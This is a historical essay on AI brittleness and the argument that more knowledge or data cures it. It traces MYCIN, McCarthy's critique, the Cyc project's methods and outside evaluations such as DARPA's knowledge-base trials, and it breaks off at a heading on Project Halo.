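# More Knowledge and More Data as a Cure for AI Brittleness, from Cyc to Reinforcement-Learning Environments

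## What brittleness is, and the argument that more coverage cures it

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is the tendency of a system to fail abruptly, often without warning, on cases that its builders neither planned for nor trained it on. A brittle program can match a specialist on the problems its builders had in mind, then give an absurd answer to one that looks only slightly different to a person. Since the early 1980s, researchers have repeatedly tried to cure brittleness by widening a system's coverage, the range of facts, situations or tasks that its builders give it by hand or through training. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, set out to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Later projects collected facts from volunteers, trained models on vast amounts of text, gave models documents to consult and, most recently, built simulated workplaces and puzzles for models to practise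 on.

Although the techniques have little in common, the reasoning behind them is much the same. People developed it while arguing about a kind of program that hardly anyone builds from scratch today.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow specialty using knowledge from human specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its builders, divides such a program into two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which is the general procedure that applies them.

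Most of MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules that draw a conclusion if certain conditions hold. An engine can run such rules forwards. Given A, it applies "if A, then B" and then "if B, then C" to conclude C. MYCIN mostly ran them backwards. To establish C, it found a rule that concludes C from B, then a rule that concludes B from A, and then asked the physician whether A was true. One rule stated that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Bacteroides*. The weight is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System*, another chapter on MYCIN, defines as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference.

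Because the rules are separate from the engine, builders can add a rule without rewriting the program. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes R1, a program that checked and completed customers' orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. The 1980 prototype had roughly 750 rules and made many mistakes. By 1986 the program had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 systems. About 35 percent of the added rules dealt with new types of computer, and somewhat under 40 percent made major refinements to what the program already covered. Adding coverage succeeded here, though in a domain where the parts could be listed.

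### McCarthy's cholera patient

The classic description of brittleness is in John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the text of a 1983 lecture. McCarthy, a computer scientist who had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense, used "brittle" to mean that expert systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually do not recognise their own limitations. These faults are separate, because a program could be very hard to extend and still reliably flag cases it cannot handle.

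McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a fair choice because within its scope it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera kills through fluid loss and the advice doesn't include replacing the fluid.

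The mistake stems from the limits of what MYCIN could represent. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. They led from findings to a recommended treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient in the meantime. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that the cholera case involves two processes at once (the antibiotic is killing the bacteria while the damaged intestines are losing fluid) and that nobody yet had a convenient formal way to express what people know about concurrent events. Bobrow and colleagues similarly say that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment helps, and that the explicit knowledge in such programs often doesn't include the limits of that knowledge.

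MYCIN also had no entry for the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the MYCIN team had finished its work. When a user entered a bacterium the program did not have, it replied "unrecognized response". A physician who sees this reply knows there is a gap, but the cholera answer has the same form as good advice. Certainty factors don't help a physician tell the difference, because they grade the evidence for a conclusion and not whether the program was built to handle the case.

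McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless. The physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and in the discussion at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's last part, he said it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Chess programs had none and played well. How much brittleness matters depends on who supervises the program and how closely they check its output.

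### The coverage argument, step by step

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence until they reach its edge, where they drop straight to "ultimate incompetence". A program for diagnosing skin diseases, they suggest, might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. People have an edge too, but their plateau is broader and their fall gentler. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what everyone knows about electrical devices (turn it off and on), then on what everyone knows about machines (smack it). Douglas Lenat led the Cyc project. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already drawn the practical conclusion, and their reasoning comes out roughly like this:

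1. The program failed on a case that its builders did not foresee.
2. A person in the same position would have fallen back on more general knowledge.
3. The program did not have that knowledge.
4. Supply the knowledge, and the program will handle the case.
5. Supply enough such knowledge, and the program will handle unforeseen cases in general.

Steps 1 to 4 are about one case at a time, and they look right for the cholera patient, provided the program can represent and use what its builders add. Step 5 is about all the cases nobody has thought of, and it does not follow from the earlier steps. It may well be true that for every case, some piece of knowledge would fix it, but that does not imply the far stronger claim that a body of knowledge small enough to build would fix nearly every case.

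It could still be true, and Lenat and colleagues give a good example of how. A medical expert system might have this rule: if the doctor asks "do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule fails when X is something people lie about. A builder could patch it with a list of embarrassing subjects, but would have to revise the list as customs change. The Cyc team proposed instead to connect the term for "asking in an interview" to general entries on communication and memory. Those entries include conditions, such as the listener understanding the message and the speaker wanting to convey it. Negating each condition produces exceptions: the patient misunderstood the question, the doctor misunderstood the reply, the patient did not want to tell the truth, or the patient misremembered. Nobody has to write these exceptions for the interview rule, and the same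 entries should also produce exceptions for a rule about witness statements or job interviews. If most general knowledge works this way, a program's competence grows faster than its knowledge base, and step 5 starts to look plausible.

The same passage describes a difficulty, which is that the list of exceptions never ends. One can always analyse an action in more detail and find new ways for it to go wrong, though these "gradually would become less and less likely". A finite knowledge base is good enough if the exceptions it leaves out are very rare in total. But if their frequencies fall slowly, as they do under some forms of Zipf's law (the item of rank k occurs with frequency roughly proportional to 1/k^s), the omitted exceptions can add up to a large share of everything that happens.

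Adding more knowledge of the same kind may not cure brittleness. McCarthy doubted that if–then rules could adequately represent common-sense facts. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. A rule of MYCIN's type holds a fact only as part of one specific procedure, so adding more such rules would only add more procedures.

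The deepest disagreement is over step 2. People may cope with surprises because they know a great deal, or they may also reason or learn in some way that programs lack, in which case adding more facts will not supply what is missing. Lenat and Feigenbaum took the first view and called it the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which holds that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. They acknowledged that this was a hypothesis, and wrote that they would have called their Breadth Hypothesis a principle if they had as much hard evidence for it as for the value of specialist knowledge. Their evidence for breadth was mostly a survey of narrow programs for language and learning that had stalled because they lacked general knowledge, which supports steps 1 to 3. Nobody had yet built a broad program, so step 5 could not be tested,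 and they acknowledged that the evidence on language would take several years to arrive.

### Failures removed and failures moved

Suppose someone adds a rule to MYCIN: if the organism is the cholera bacterium, also replace lost fluids. The program now recommends the right treatment for cholera. Whether it is less brittle depends on how it handles the next disease that kills in a way the antibiotic doesn't block. If it still fails there, the new rule has only moved the failures to cases further from those its rules cover. Suppose the builders had instead given it a working model of how patients lose fluid, weaken and die while treatments take time to act. If it then handled diseases that no such rule mentions, they would have removed a class of failures.

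MYCIN provides a small example of the former. Its builders report in *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984) that they gave it a rule stating that a male patient is not pregnant, which stopped it from pursuing pointless lines of questioning. But when McCarthy "maliciously" told the program that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, it accepted this. The rule covered pregnancy but not the related fact that amniotic fluid cannot come from a male patient.

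Moving a failure can be well worth the money. Digital had good reason to be pleased with R1, regardless of how the program would have handled orders outside its domain. But moving a failure and removing it look alike to the people working on a project, because in both cases they find an error, add something, and the error goes away. MYCIN's builders wrote that "we are always tempted to add more parameters and rules" before making radical changes to the whole framework, and they expected this to slow them in finding corrections for fundamental limitations.

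### Training data and distribution shift

Most later systems learn from examples, so the vocabulary changes. Training data are the examples a system learns from, such as labelled photographs, pages of text, recorded drives, or scored attempts at a task. The training distribution is the mix of cases those examples come from, meaning which kinds occur and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one the system encounters in use. For example, a model that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs undergoes a distribution shift when someone uses it with a night camera.

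A model can do well in testing and still fail often in use. Suppose it always gets one kind of case wrong and everything else right, and that kind makes up 0.1 percent of the training distribution. Its error rate on fresh examples from the same distribution will be about 0.1 percent. If that kind makes up 20 percent of the cases in use, the error rate there will be 20 percent, even though the model has not changed. More generally, a kind of case with share p in training, share q in use and error rate e adds p × e to the error that developers measure and q × e to the error that users meet. When p is close to zero, developers can learn almost nothing about e from the error they measure.

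The coverage argument applies to learned models with little change. Developers add missing examples instead of missing rules, and step 5 becomes the claim that enough examples will let the model handle cases nobody collected. This claim is more plausible for learned models than it was for MYCIN, because they are built to generalise and can often handle cases that lie between their examples. It is also harder to check. Anyone can read a few hundred rules and see that fluid loss is missing, but when a model has been trained on a very large body of text, it may be hard to tell whether a test case is new to it or nearly the same as something in that text.

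### Three tests

Whether a given attempt removed failures or moved them is an empirical matter, and these questions apply to hand-written facts as much as to training tasks:

1. Does each new area need fewer additions than the last?
2. Does performance rise on cases unlike those that the builders added?
3. Does the system recognise when a case is beyond it?

In the autumn of 1985, each encyclopedia article that Lenat and colleagues encoded required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, and said that a failure to converge would itself be an interesting finding about common sense. The rate should fall if general knowledge gets reused the way the interview example suggests, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as similarity between successive articles. Someone who has just encoded an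 article on lions will find one on tigers easy, but will learn little from this about how many new entries an article on cheese would need.

Performance on cases unlike those a system was built for is more direct evidence of whether more coverage has removed brittleness or only moved it, but it is harder to measure. Evaluators have to set aside cases the builders did not see, and they need grounds for thinking these cases differ in kind from the rest. A higher score on new cases of familiar kinds shows improvement only on those kinds.

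The other half of McCarthy's definition is recognising limits, and a system can improve in every other respect without getting better at this. MYCIN recognised its limits when given an unknown bacterium but not when given cholera. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers. Some said yes, if someone kept its database current. Others said that despite its high scores it was not even close to usable, except experimentally, because it could not recognise its own limitations.

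## 1984 to 1995: Cyc and the plan to write common sense down by hand

Lenat started Cyc with Mary Shepherd in September 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The name comes from "encyclopedia". Lenat had spent the previous decade on two learning programs, AM and Eurisko, which made discoveries for a while and then stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed how little knowledge the programs started with.

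Cyc's builders therefore planned to write down much more knowledge by hand. In *Enabling Agents to Work Together*, Guha and Lenat (1994) described this as a test of whether enough knowledge would spare researchers much of the work on clever algorithms.

### The bet

Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to draw analogies between distant fields as well as fall back on general facts. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and borrow military advice, such as containing it. If this works, any specialist knowledge can serve as general knowledge, because any of it might supply a useful analogy.

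The proposed mechanism was to match concepts from two fields and then look for gaps. Suppose the program has matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the knowledge base has a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, but no similar rule for medicine, the program can propose a medical version and make most of the word substitutions itself.

The evidence for this was thin. Lenat and colleagues admitted that it was hard to give an example that did not look contrived, and they pointed instead to Thomas Edison's notes on his inventions and to the reader's own habits of thought. Matching also turns up bad analogies, such as their example that juries have twelve members and doughnuts sell by the dozen. They planned to write heuristics for telling good analogies from bad ones, so analogy would also need much hand-written knowledge.

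Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected a large knowledge base to be easier to extend than a small one. To add an entry for patients, a builder could copy the entry for students, which already recorded that students are people who receive a service, and change the service to medical care. A base with a couple of hundred entries rarely has one close enough to copy. But finding the right entry takes longer as the base grows. They thought the search time might rise with the logarithm of the base's size, and said that only trying would show which effect was larger.

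### From 400 articles to 30,000

The Cyc team planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, roughly 1,000 paragraphs, choosing articles as different as possible. Two articles counted as the same type if someone could easily produce the second by copying and editing the first. Cheese and cheesemaking were different types. The team expected to have about 10,000 entries after this phase, around half of them very general. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 99 percent, some 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years.

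The Cyc team started with an article about coke, the fuel. It describes coke as a hard, gray, porous material that remains after bituminous coal is heated without air and that helps extract metal from ore. The team encoded these facts, then moved each one to the most general entry for which it held. For example, they moved the fact that coke contains traces of other elements to the entry for mixtures. Next they wrote down what the article's author had taken for granted, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that nobody would turn coal into coke, or use up coke on ore, unless the product was worth more than what went in. Each of these facts depends on others, so the team repeated this step until they reached basic facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics.

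Finally, they collected questions that anyone who had read the article should be able to answer. When Cyc got one wrong, they added a fact or a reasoning method. They occasionally went back to the questions from earlier articles. This was a sensible way to find omissions, but it couldn't show whether Cyc could cope with unforeseen cases, because the questions came from articles the team had just encoded.

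By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the whole job would take under a million entries, 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about a decade. They reached the figure of a million in several ways. One was to multiply 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 entries each, which gives 900,000. Another came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours before age 21. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because each is a product of rough guesses. Minsky's is also an estimate of how much people remember, and a program might need more or less than that. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20 to 50 percent of the total would be enough, but for lack of data they based this on the assumption that useful analogies are spread evenly across all concepts.

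### The prediction of 0.1 entries per article

Finishing this work depended on how far the number of new common-sense entries needed per article fell from dozens towards the team's guess of 0.1. At two dozen per article, 30,000 articles would require 720,000 new entries, compared with 3,000 at the guessed rate. If the rate stayed high, there would also be little reason to expect the need for new entries to stop at the end of the encyclopedia.

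Lenat and colleagues said in advance what they would do if the rate did not fall. People entering articles would need tools for adding common sense as they went, and someone would have to monitor whether terms kept their meanings. The team might also have to organise the knowledge differently, perhaps by connecting it to simulations of the world, to keep it from continuing "to explode in size". They did not say that such a failure would count against the idea that breadth cures brittleness.

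They wrote that it would be time to rethink the entire project if, after a few years, they were not close to representing the 400 articles, one of each type. They were more lenient about the test that bears most directly on brittleness, which was to connect Cyc to expert systems and other programs and measure how much they improved. If there was no improvement, those programs might have to be written inside Cyc, or Cyc might not have reached the "knee of the curve" yet, so a bad result could become a reason to keep adding knowledge.

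Four years later, Lenat (1989) reported in *When Will Machines Learn?* that Cyc had about half a million entries, that its set of basic terms had begun to converge, and that each new fact was taking less work to add. The team had predicted this trend. But Lenat did not report how many new entries each article required, either there or in a longer 1995 report, *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*. Lenat described divergence as two people using one term in different senses, or entering the same knowledge under different names. A well-run team could avoid both problems and still need dozens of new entries for every article.

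### From frames to logic

Cyc's builders first stored its knowledge in frames. A frame holds the knowledge base's information about one thing in named slots, each with a value. The frame for coke had a colour slot with the value "gray" and a hardness slot with the value "high". The hardness slot soon caused trouble, because coke is hard for a fuel but soft next to diamond, so the team replaced it with a slot for hardness relative to other solid fuels. The team also found six possible meanings for an article's statement that grebes have small wings. The wings might be small in centimetres, for example, or small compared with the bird's other parts. The author meant that they are small in proportion to the bird's body, by the standards of aquatic birds. The team gave each meaning its own slot.

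Slots had their own frames, which often included a recipe for working out a missing value. One slot listed the ways a process can fail, and the program could use the recipe in that slot's frame to produce the exceptions to the interview rule.

A slot relates two things, the subject of the frame and the value, and many everyday statements do not fit this pattern. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things. Statements about beliefs contain other statements, and so does "an expert entered this rule in 1975". The team therefore moved to first-order predicate calculus, a standard logical language with variables and with symbols for "every" and "some", and added some extensions. In that language, "every married person married someone" becomes

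∀x (Married(x) → ∃y MarriedTo(x, y))

which means that for every x, if x is married, there is some y to whom x is married. The change also goes some way towards meeting McCarthy's complaint about if–then rules, because an inference engine can use a logical statement for several purposes, such as checking a conjecture or making a plan.

### Defaults, arguments and microtheories

In ordinary logic a general statement with one exception is false, and nearly every common-sense statement has exceptions. For example, you can't see other people's hearts, unless you are a surgeon operating on one. Cyc's builders therefore treated most assertions as true by default, meaning true until something overrides them. *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006), a retrospective by Kathy Panton and colleagues, lists five truth values: always true, true by default, unknown, false by default and always false.

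Cyc originally attached a numerical certainty factor to each assertion, much as MYCIN did. According to Lenat, the problem was that people made the numbers up. Someone who wanted one rule to narrowly override another would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place, and because any two numbers can be compared, each adjustment could affect how the rule ranked against others that its author had never considered. With dozens of people writing hundreds of thousands of rules, this would be unmanageable. The team kept numbers only where they had real statistics. Elsewhere they could enter a statement such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B", and the program compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

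Suppose Cyc has the default that dogs have four legs and an unqualified entry that a dog called Rex has three. Cyc then has an argument from the default that Rex has four legs and an argument from the entry that he doesn't. Other things being equal, it gives priority to the argument that doesn't rest on a default, so it concludes that Rex has three. If nobody has entered anything about Rex's missing leg, Cyc concludes that he has four, a reasonable guess that a person would also make. But only an exception that is in the knowledge base, or that the engine can derive from it, overrides a default, so an exception nobody foresaw may produce a wrong answer without warning.

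Cyc also needed a way to handle contradictions. Panton and colleagues give the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that there are no vampires. Both statements are right, one about fiction and the other about the world. Cyc puts assertions that share the same background assumptions into groups called microtheories. The assertions in a microtheory must be consistent with each other, but they may contradict those in another. "Fluorine is a gas" is in a microtheory for normal physical conditions, so nobody has to repeat the temperature and pressure for every such fact. When the program takes an assertion from one microtheory into another, it has to add any assumptions the two do not share. In a microtheory about total darkness, the assertion about seeing noses therefore applies only if there is enough light, so it causes no contradiction.

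Microtheories also save time, since the program can ignore those that are irrelevant to a question. But somebody or something has to pick the relevant ones. If the program reasons in the wrong microtheory, it can correctly derive an answer from assumptions that do not hold. Something similar happened with MYCIN and the cholera patient.

### Why Cyc gave up complete inference

An inference procedure is complete if it can derive every conclusion that follows from the statements in the knowledge base. Complete procedures exist for first-order logic, but none can always tell when a conclusion does *not* follow, so a search may run forever. The size of the knowledge base is also a problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. One common solution is to restrict the language until inference becomes fast, and Cyc's team started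 out that way, with frames. When they later wanted a language that could express beliefs and statements about statements, they gave up completeness instead.

Cyc's developers separated its knowledge, which they wrote in the logical language, from the methods it used to reason quickly. By 1989 it had two dozen specialised inference methods. One, inheritance, passes the properties of a class down to its members, so whatever holds for fuels in general also holds for coke. For reasoning about time, R. V. Guha worked out 50 relations between stretches of time, such as one ending during another. Lenat said the aim was to handle 99 percent of the common cases in everyday life. Cyc could not easily represent "the Cantor set of moments from three to four p.m." (an infinitely fragmented collection of instants), which most people cannot easily represent either.

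Accepting incomplete inference was probably the right engineering decision, but it weakens step 4 of the coverage argument, which says that the program will handle a case once you supply the missing knowledge. The program may have all the knowledge it needs and still not find the answer. Someone then has to write a new inference method, which makes it harder to claim that only knowledge is missing. The 99 percent target doesn't resolve this problem, because it applies to common cases and brittleness mostly involves uncommon ones.

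### Napoleon and Wellington

McCarthy suggested to the Cyc team a pair of sentences that show how much a reader supplies: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Anyone who understands them can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and that Wellington heard about the death, though neither sentence mentions these things. Lenat and colleagues listed four general facts behind the two conclusions. With the steps between them filled in, the reasoning is roughly this:

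1. Wellington's sadness is a reaction to Napoleon's death. Readers assume this because one sentence follows the other.
2. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it and have some interest in it. So Wellington was conscious of the death.
3. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it. So Wellington was still alive when the news arrived.
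4. People live for a single continuous interval of time. Napoleon's had ended and Wellington's had not, so Wellington outlived Napoleon.
5. People can't be in two places at once. Wellington was in Europe and not on St. Helena, so Wellington did not witness the death and must have heard of it.

This establishes that Wellington heard of Napoleon's death, but it doesn't explain why a reader finds that unsurprising. To explain it, the team listed seven more facts. The doings of famous people are widely publicised, and these include their deaths. Important contemporaries are especially likely to hear of them, and so are people who had a close relationship with the person, which can include enemies. Wellington and Napoleon were both important contemporaries and bitter enemies, and European countries had been in regular communication for centuries. If Napoleon's barber had died on St. Helena that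 day, we would not expect Wellington to have heard.

The team then asked why news travels. Somebody saw Napoleon die or saw his body and told somebody else, who told others, until the news reached Wellington. The listeners were curious, and the tellers enjoyed feeling important or hoped for a reward. To represent these motives, the team wrote a hierarchy of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top and curiosity further down.

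Most of these facts are very general, and the same entries would help with a story about a film star's divorce. The coverage argument depends on this kind of reuse. But the example also shows how hard it is to finish the list. All of the facts concern how Wellington learned of the death, and none explains why the death of a bitter enemy should make anyone sad. A reader can think of reasons, such as respect for a great opponent, but each would need its own entries.

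### Encoding what texts leave out

The original plan was to encode both what the encyclopedia states and what its writers assume readers already know. Over the next decade the emphasis moved to the assumptions. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum were calling them much more important, and in 1994 Guha and Lenat described Cyc's subject matter as what a high school teacher assumes students know before their first class. Lenat's 1995 report describes the work as "automating the white space in documents". Its examples include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

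Panton and colleagues write that the first task was to encode the knowledge that lets a reader work out that Lincoln was no longer President two months after his assassination, rather than the fact that he was assassinated. They write as if this had been the idea from the start, but the 1985 plan budgeted 150 person-years for entering the encyclopedia's articles.

The shift made sense because a program that can read can get stated facts from books, but hardly anyone writes down that people must be awake to eat. The team also thought a program could not learn to read without such knowledge. In one of Lenat's example sentences, Mary pours water into a kettle and, after it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese uses different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the water is cold the first time and hot the second. Lenat therefore expected hand-coding to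 be needed only until a crossover, after which Cyc would learn mostly on its own and from online texts. In 1989, the crossover was due around the end of 1994.

The shift from encyclopedia articles to unstated knowledge made progress harder to measure. An encyclopedia has a known number of articles, so one can count how many are finished and how many new entries each requires, but nobody has a list of everything that texts leave unsaid. Lenat also argued, reasonably, in 1995 that the number of assertions was misleading. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one general assertion that different occupations are mostly unconnected replaced a million separate statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The size of the knowledge base therefore doesn't measure its coverage.

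### The position in 1995

By November 1995 Cyc had taken about a person-century of work, half of the 1987 estimate. Lenat reported roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms (assertions that the system takes as given), along with millions more that Cyc had inferred and stored. Hundreds of the microtheories covered everyday situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. Cyc was still "moving toward" the point where it could support learning from text.

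One of Cyc's working prototypes checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees who were hired before they were born or who were their own emergency contacts. Lenat thought Cyc could also catch the typing error in a sentence about someone resting bare toes on a warm wooden "sock" instead of "dock". Narrow programs miss mistakes like these. But Lenat gave no scores for the prototypes and did not compare them with simpler programs, although under the 1985 plan, success was to be measured by how much other programs' performance improved. Lenat also left open how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, writing, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically."

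## What outsiders found when they examined Cyc

Lenat expected experience to show how far programs could get without common sense, but people outside the project had few chances to test what Cyc added. In 2015, the researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody had still published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Earlier evaluations were partial. A visiting computer scientist looked it over in 1994, the US defence research agency DARPA ran trials of systems built on it in 1998, and researchers on a later project tested it with a chemistry exam. None of these evaluations was designed to measure brittleness, though the DARPA trials came fairly close.

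### Pratt's visit in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer science professor, visited the project in 1994 and wrote a report. He found Cyc impressive as an experiment, but a bit unstable and hardly mature enough to work outside a narrow range of tasks. He had prepared a list of questions but did not get to work through it. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a message in an online discussion, summarises some of the gaps he reported. Cyc contained the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue.

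The message's author got the impression that everything depended on whether someone had entered the particular fact, and that only a few facts led to others, as "male" led to "masculine".

A few questions from one visit, retold second-hand, can't show how often Cyc failed. But the blue sky is a useful example because general knowledge would not have helped. In the Cyc team's interview example, a program could work out the exceptions from general entries about communication, but no everyday principle leads from "Earth has an atmosphere" to "the sky is blue". A physicist can derive the color from the way air scatters sunlight; everyone else knows it from looking at the sky. People learn many facts like this by seeing and touching things, and Cyc's builders had to enter them one at a time.

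The message also mentions that shortly before Pratt's visit, the team had shrunk Cyc to a quarter of its size by removing redundant assertions.

### The Persian Gulf questions

The DARPA trials were part of a three-year, $34 million program called High Performance Knowledge Bases, which aimed to make large knowledge bases much faster to build. One task was to help intelligence analysts during an international crisis. The organisers invented a conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and asked questions such as what Iran would risk by closing it. One acceptable answer was economic sanctions, because closing the strait would violate the freedom of the seas and harm many states.

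Two teams competed, Teknowledge using Cyc and a team led by the contractor SAIC using only Cyc's most general terms, along with various other knowledge bases. The trial therefore compared the whole of Cyc with its top layer, although the teams also differed in their software and in how well prepared they were.

The organisers wrote their questions as templates with blanks. One template asked what risks or rewards some country or group would face in taking some action. Filling in the blanks could produce billions of questions, far too many for anyone to store the answers. In June 1998 the trial went like this:

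1. Each system answered sample questions that its builders had already had for some time.
2. It answered about 110 new questions, and then the same ones again after its builders had spent four days improving it.
3. It answered a fresh batch similar to the one in step 2.
4. The organisers changed the crisis scenario, allowed several days for adding knowledge, and repeated steps 2 and 3 with new questions.

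Experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand. They gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 3 for its correctness, its explanation, its sources and how the system had represented the question.

Average scores rose after each four-day repair and were about as high on the fresh batch as on the repaired one. This suggests that the builders had added somewhat general knowledge rather than just patching individual questions. The results were less encouraging on a stricter measure, the share of answered questions that got full marks for correctness. For both systems, this share was roughly 60 percent in the first round, rose to 70 percent after the repairs, and fell back to 60 percent on the fresh batch.

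Teknowledge's system, which was built on Cyc, did better overall, answering more questions in every batch and getting more of them right. If we count only the questions each system answered, Teknowledge led by nearly ten percentage points on the sample questions, was about level with the other system on the new questions of the first round, and led by roughly ten points again after the scenario changed. The coverage argument predicts the second lead, since broad knowledge should matter most when the situation differs from the one the builders prepared for. It doesn't explain the first lead, which came on questions both teams had been able to study in advance.

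This evidence still comes from only one change of scenario and one pair of teams. The builders also had the templates in advance and time to prepare for the new scenario, so most of the test questions were new cases of a familiar kind. Both systems did poorly when the organisers judged each answer by its worst mark on the four criteria, as a demanding user would, though Teknowledge got a 2 or a 3 about twice as often as SAIC.

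Cyc had less of an advantage on the more specialised problem of working out how military engineers could get past a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel. Teknowledge and a group from the University of Edinburgh built their planners in Cyc. Groups from the University of Southern California and George Mason University used their own planners, which had the best combinations of problems attempted and points scored. The judges rated both planners as performing at an expert level.

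The two leading groups disagreed about what happens as coverage grows. George Mason's system went from attempting 47.5 percent of the problems to 80 percent, with almost no loss of correctness. The Southern California group thought that perfect scores might become impossible as a system covered more of the task, because the parts interact. Once a planner covers mine clearing, for example, it has to treat fording a river differently. If the group is right, adding new knowledge also requires revising some of the old, and a project could fall behind even if each addition is correct.

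### How much of Cyc other builders could reuse

The first test from the opening section is whether each new area needs fewer additions than the last. DARPA's program produced the closest thing to an outside measurement of this. In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied how much prior knowledge the teams reused in the first year, and found that some kinds helped more than others. They measured the rate of reuse as k/n, where n is the number of terms a task needs and k is the number of those terms already in an existing knowledge base.

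*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) gives more detailed figures from SRI, a research institute on the SAIC team. SRI started with roughly 3,000 general terms derived from Cyc and spent two years building a knowledge base for the crisis questions. One question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. The general terms covered weapons, hostile acts, who performed an act, what device they used, and whether one period came after another. They did not include ballistic missiles, so SRI added these as a kind of weapon. The Cyc team hoped general knowledge would work this way, with the general terms already in place and only one specific term to add.

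Across the whole job, though, the general terms supplied only 16 percent of what SRI needed. Of the axioms its system used to answer questions, 8 percent came from Cyc's top layer. Coverage varied greatly by subject. Cyc had everything SRI needed for time and for paths, such as a pipeline from one place to another. For space, it covered bordering on something but not "eastern" or "western". It had many of the terms needed for political actions and interests but lacked many others.

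So Cyc seems to have reached the point of needing few new entries about time, a subject that comes up in nearly every topic and has a limited number of basic relations. It had not reached that point for the things that people and governments do. Someone who looked only at subjects like time would expect Cyc to be nearly finished after a few years' work.

SRI reused Cyc's vocabulary but not its common-sense rules, so these figures may understate Cyc's value. The teams in DARPA's program had also received a larger portion of Cyc that included rules, but SRI took only the general terms. These came with about 16,400 axioms, nearly all of which stated relations such as one thing being a kind of another, and none of which had the form "if this, then that". SRI's final selection included 2,544 of them. A team with all of Cyc's rules might have reused much more, which would fit Teknowledge's better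 results, but SRI's figures cannot confirm this.

SRI reused far more of its own recent work. By the final evaluation, well over half of what it needed was already in the knowledge base it had built just beforehand. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) notes that many of the second year's questions were repeats from the first, so some of this reuse reflects how similar the tasks were. It also notes that reuse is harder because knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's. SRI and a Stanford group, for example, had both covered support for terrorist attacks. One treated it as a type of event and the other as a property of an action, and they had to hold a meeting to choose.

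SRI's additions on top of Cyc's terms also show failures moving outwards. One template asked what interests typically underlie a decision to take some action. SRI noticed that many such questions share an answer pattern, because countries and groups act to further their interests. It wrote the pattern once and then filled in pairs of actions and interests, such as imposing sanctions and wanting to punish someone. People with no training in logic could supply the pairs, and new pairs needed no extra debugging.

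Of ten sample questions from this template, six fitted the pattern. One of the others asked why an enemy of Iran would oppose a pipeline through Iran. To answer it, a program needs to represent who profits from pipelines, and also that enemies oppose whatever benefits their opponents. Another asked about a military capability instead of an interest, so it needed a different kind of answer. SRI concentrated on the six, which was sensible with a deadline approaching, but a good general rule did not cover four of the ten questions, even within one published template.

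### Project Halo

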